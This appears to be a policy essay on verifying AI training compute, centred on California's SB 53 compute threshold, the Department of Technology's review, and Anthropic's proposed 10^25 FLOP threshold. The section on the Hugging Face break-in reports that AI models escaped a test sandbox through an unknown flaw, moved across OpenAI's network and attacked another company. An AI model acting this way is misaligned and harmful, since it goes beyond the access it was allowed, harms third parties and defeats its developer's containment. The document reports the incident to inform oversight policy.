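METR used that right to disclose when it stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was important because readers now know that they can't fully check those conclusions. A law could guarantee auditors the same right and give the regulator the unredacted report.

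### Measurement built into chips

Every method so far relies partly on records that a person could alter. A meter inside the chip could count operations as they happen and sign the total so that tampering could be detected. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level measures in April 2026 and rated this one as still needing research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine's low-level software can access them.

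Ansari compares three designs. Engineers could adapt the existing counters, which would be cheapest but easiest to cheat. They could spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Or they could put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. The enclosure is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors for agreements between rival states.

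The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach most data centres between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the amount and allocation of compute among what governments can verify now or soon. Both can be right, because a cooperative cloud provider can supply these figures today, but figures that remain reliable despite deliberate cheating will take much longer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that a well-resourced opponent can also modify today's chips.

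Equipment outside the chip might be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for the operator of a group of chips to prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work on them. The auditor would check that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are consistent with each other. The method could support a count of training compute, but it doesn't show whether the declared work is legal.

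Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed what enforcing an international agreement would require. They think inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work could together control any known data centre, with shutdown as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also feasible while so few factories can make them. They expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Better meters wouldn't help with that, because inspectors can only read meters at sites they know about.

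A state reporting law needs much less verification than a treaty does. The leading American developers are well-known companies that would find it hard to hide a large data centre from their investors, landlords and electricity suppliers. An auditor who can compare a company's logs with its bills and meter readings would probably be enough for California or Illinois.

### Secrecy, security and cost

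Companies object that checks would expose their methods. A full log, unlike a compute total, would reveal what experiments they run and what data they use. An auditor can work on the company's premises and take away only the totals, much as a financial auditor does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a technical design that would go further, in which a sealed environment analyses the records and releases only a disclosure in a format both sides agreed beforehand. Until such systems are ready, auditors will have to see some secrets, and the law will need penalties for leaking them.

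Access also creates security risks. Spies and competitors would want a copy of the log, and an auditor's laptop may be easier to break into than the developer's network. These risks are a good reason to keep the detailed records where they are and limit how many people can read them, but a weaker reason to avoid checking altogether, since a regulator can compare power use with a reported total without access to the model or its code.

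Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who see chip tracking as a step towards mass surveillance. It compares tracking with American rules for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and record sales. The writer guesses that similar rules for chips would raise their prices by a few per cent. The comparison works well for a few dozen large data centres, but less well if falling compute requirements led governments to track small clusters in universities and ordinary businesses.

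Some methods cost far more than others. A reporting format costs little, but protected computing modes, which produce proof of what a chip ran, slow an H100 by about 20%, according to *IMMACULATE* (2026). That would add about $14 million to a $70 million training run. A regulator could limit the burden by asking every large developer for a total and a meter reading, and having auditors check the logs only when the two disagree or the total is within a factor of two of a threshold.

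## A worked case: California's compute threshold in its first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. In December, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of the models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, the law's compute threshold. The threshold explains only the second of these problems, although people have blamed it for both.

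### What the law is for

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. In his veto message, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). SB 53 also covers only large models, but it requires much less of their developers.

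When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener said its purpose was "to understand and reduce risk" (California Governor's Office, 2025). The law also put understanding first in practice. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as flexible, with transparency duties that would produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explains that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows the state to check it.

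The study's contributors know the law well, but some have since gone to work for organizations with a stake in it. One is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

After one year, it is far too early to tell whether the law has made a catastrophe less likely, but we can check whether the state received the evidence it needed to keep the law up to date.

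### The review due on 1 January 2027

The Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Legislature gave each definition a goal. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover companies with ample resources. For the review, a model therefore matters because it is among the most advanced, regardless of the resources used to build it.

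The statute requires the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute fits the first two preferences well, at least for models far from the threshold. The department must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Algorithmic efficiency is not among the listed factors, although the general instruction to assess recent evidence and developments is broad enough to include it.

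The California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form, with an optional box for each definition. It said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, might publish them under the sender's name, and didn't want confidential or proprietary information. Those are normal conditions for a public consultation, but they ruled out the most useful evidence, because a developer that regards its compute totals as trade secrets could not have submitted them this way.

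As of August, the state's list of reports owed to the legislature (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed nothing filed. The department's first report isn't due until 1 January 2027, but almost everything relevant to it happened after the consultation closed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The sandbox's only opening was an internal service that fetched software packages from public sites. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained extra privileges, and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.

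They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators think an AI agent had inferred that the site might hold the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent used two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code. Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently linked to hacking tests.

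Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI later said the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In a fuller account on 26 August, it said an internal research model was mainly responsible. Such a model has no customers, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

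### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

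One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, except during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. The exception may not apply, because the test was meant to bring out hacking rather than deception. Even then, it is doubtful whether breaking out of a sandbox counts as deceiving the developer.

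Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who made December's disclosure, has blamed the compute threshold instead. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology site, he said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The threshold may have been a second obstacle, because the training compute of OpenAI's models isn't public. It can't have been the decisive one, as a comparison of possible changes to the law shows:

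| Compute threshold | Incidents that developers must report | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | As now | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | As now | No |
| 10^26 FLOP | Any loss of control, with or without injury | Only if a model involved was above 10^26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Any loss of control, with or without injury | Very probably |

Lowering the threshold would have changed nothing without a wider definition of an incident. The wider definition would have been enough on its own if any of the models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

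The state's actions fit this reading. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Newsom's executive order in September had asked for ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

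The lawsuit also gives some idea of how much the reporting duty misses. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. If so, someone who relied on public disclosures would have known of at most a third of them. No court has tested the allegation, and a loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack. The state learned the number by investigating the company after a scandal, which is a slow and expensive way to collect an indicator.

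The state may have received some information privately, through large developers' summaries of risk from internal use. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned any of the escapes in its summaries.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In a statement on 4 December, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less compute than the threshold. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

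Some frontier models were below the 10^26 threshold. This matters more than the fact that most models were below it, because companies release many small models that nobody would expect to reach it. Whether SB 53 is meant to cover the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger, there is no reason to leave out a model that advanced the frontier in the year of its release.

Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, since developing even one model above the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, or report incidents involving one. The law might not apply at all to a rival that trained all its models as efficiently.

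The statement doesn't name the models or give a total for any of them, so a frontier model might have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training. The clarification doesn't establish how Anthropic counted synthetic data or whether any of these models learned from a larger one. A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, suspects that one of the company's Opus models may be partly distilled from its larger Mythos model. If so, the Opus model could be below the threshold only because SB 53 leaves out the larger model's compute.

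No outsider has checked the claim, and needing less compute than rivals is good advertising for Anthropic. But McCandlish used it to argue for stricter rules that would cover more of Anthropic's models, and he acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors. I would be surprised if the claim were false, though it is quite possible that Anthropic chose a favourable counting method.

Outsiders had little chance of discovering any of this themselves. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would be more than three times the actual figure if McCandlish meant those models. Part of the error may come from assuming the wrong number format for the chips. Nesov now guesses that several Opus models are below the threshold and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models are above it.

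Spending figures don't show whether a particular model crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, that would pay for roughly 140 training runs at the threshold. The review is supposed to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, but near the threshold they can't verify the compute definition unless the state obtains the developers' records.

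### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold a starting point. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a lower threshold in a framework aimed mainly at the federal government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

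The spending test fills a gap in SB 53. Suppose a new company has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing. It could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without becoming a large frontier developer under SB 53, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's version would cover the company because it spends enough on research.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses, but only for a short time. If efficiency improves threefold to twentyfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after 9 to 25 months. Anthropic seems to expect this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants a review at least once a year and an eventual move from compute to capability tests.

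Critics attacked Anthropic's plans from both sides after Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill the company had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The objection is strong if compute is the only test, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which many startups can afford. It is much weaker against the June framework, whose revenue and spending tests would exempt nearly all startups. However, those tests use fixed dollar amounts, so more companies would cross them as the industry grew.

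AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues more broadly that the audits and outside evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in September require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest companies can afford more easily than their smaller rivals. That concern about cost is fair, but lowering the compute threshold while keeping a high revenue or spending test does little to protect incumbents, because the extra models it covers belong to large companies. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he admits he can't see the other developers' data.

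Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked bill was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that the danger would have to be both foreseeable and imminent. The provision most damaging to monitoring would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California could get a better compute threshold but lose the reports on what happens above it. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

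### The November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends new state laws. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom commissioned the work in his September order and that four outside experts advised on it. Its reporting proposals would correct the fault that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and the deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

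The recommendations would also give the state a new indicator, the share of each company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by Wiblin, explains that companies would report this every quarter as part of a breakdown of their computing use. The state could cap the share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin supports the plan but warns that the law will have to define AI research so that companies can't relabel it.

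These reports would not show how much compute went into any particular model. A company might truthfully report that 30% of its compute went to automated research whether its newest model used just over 10^26 FLOP or far less. The state would need a separate compute total for each model.

The recommendations listed by CalMatters don't include a change to the compute threshold. The governor's order focused on incidents, evaluators and emergency shutdown, and the Department of Technology is already responsible for reviewing the definitions. But if the legislature widened the definition of an incident without changing the definition of "frontier model", a company that lost control of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would still have no duty to tell the state. December's disclosure suggests that some of the most capable models are also below the threshold.

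The legislature returns on 7 December. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 13 months after McCandlish's statement. If efficiency improves threefold to twentyfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would by then take between about 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24. At the fast end, even a new threshold of 10^25 would already be too high to cover that ability when the law took effect.

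Two routes are quicker. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra's response to the report did not mention the cap on AI research by AI.

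### Applying the tests

SB 53 contains no deviation tests. The tests in this table are examples of what the legislature could have written in 2025, with limits chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | Indicator and test | What happened in 2026 | Would the test have failed? | How the state could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models take more than 10^26 FLOP | Training compute of models that advance the frontier; fails if any is below 10^26 | Some Claude models were below it | Yes, once Anthropic disclosed it on 4 December | Only from the company's voluntary statement |
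| A few leading developers train above 10^26 | Number of models above it; fails if more than double or less than half the forecast | A handful by July, against a forecast of 10 in January and 30 a year later | Probably, for being too low | By counting transparency reports, though these leave out unreleased models |
| Developers with over $500 million in revenue make the most widely used models | Users of smaller developers' models; fails above 50 million | No comparable figures | Unknown | It had no source |
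| Serious incidents meet the reporting definition | Known break-ins by AI models; fails if one carries no duty to report | The attack on Hugging Face | Yes, in July | From public posts, then from its own investigation |
| People do or check most AI research | Share that AI completes with only high-level direction; fails above 10% at any large developer | 26% at Anthropic in August, up from 1% in March | Yes, by August | Only because Anthropic published it |

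McCandlish's statement suggests that the count of models above 10^26 FLOP was low partly because better algorithms, at least at Anthropic, produced some of the gains that forecasters expected from larger training runs. An official who saw only the low count might have concluded that the law was exempting ordinary developers as intended, when it was failing to cover models at the frontier.

The result of the frontier-model test also depends on its persistence rule. If the rule required confirmation from a second developer, the test would not yet have failed, because no other company has published comparable figures. Requiring confirmation guards against rough outside estimates, so it makes less sense when a developer volunteers that its own models are below the threshold.

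The state could have had the compute figures much earlier, because Anthropic could calculate each model's total from its own logs before releasing it. Large developers were already sending the Office of Emergency Services summaries about internal use, usually every three months. If SB 53 had required those summaries to include each new model's training compute, with separate amounts for pre-training, post-training and synthetic data, the state might have seen the problem months before December. The requirement would also have to cover models below 10^26 FLOP, or it would miss the models in question.

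The Department of Technology can still consider McCandlish's statement, because its duty to assess recent evidence isn't limited to comments received by 1 June. But the Department's deadline is only four weeks after the statement, and the review clause gives it no power to demand the missing totals. It can ask developers to supply them in confidence, and can recommend that the legislature make reporting them compulsory before the next review.
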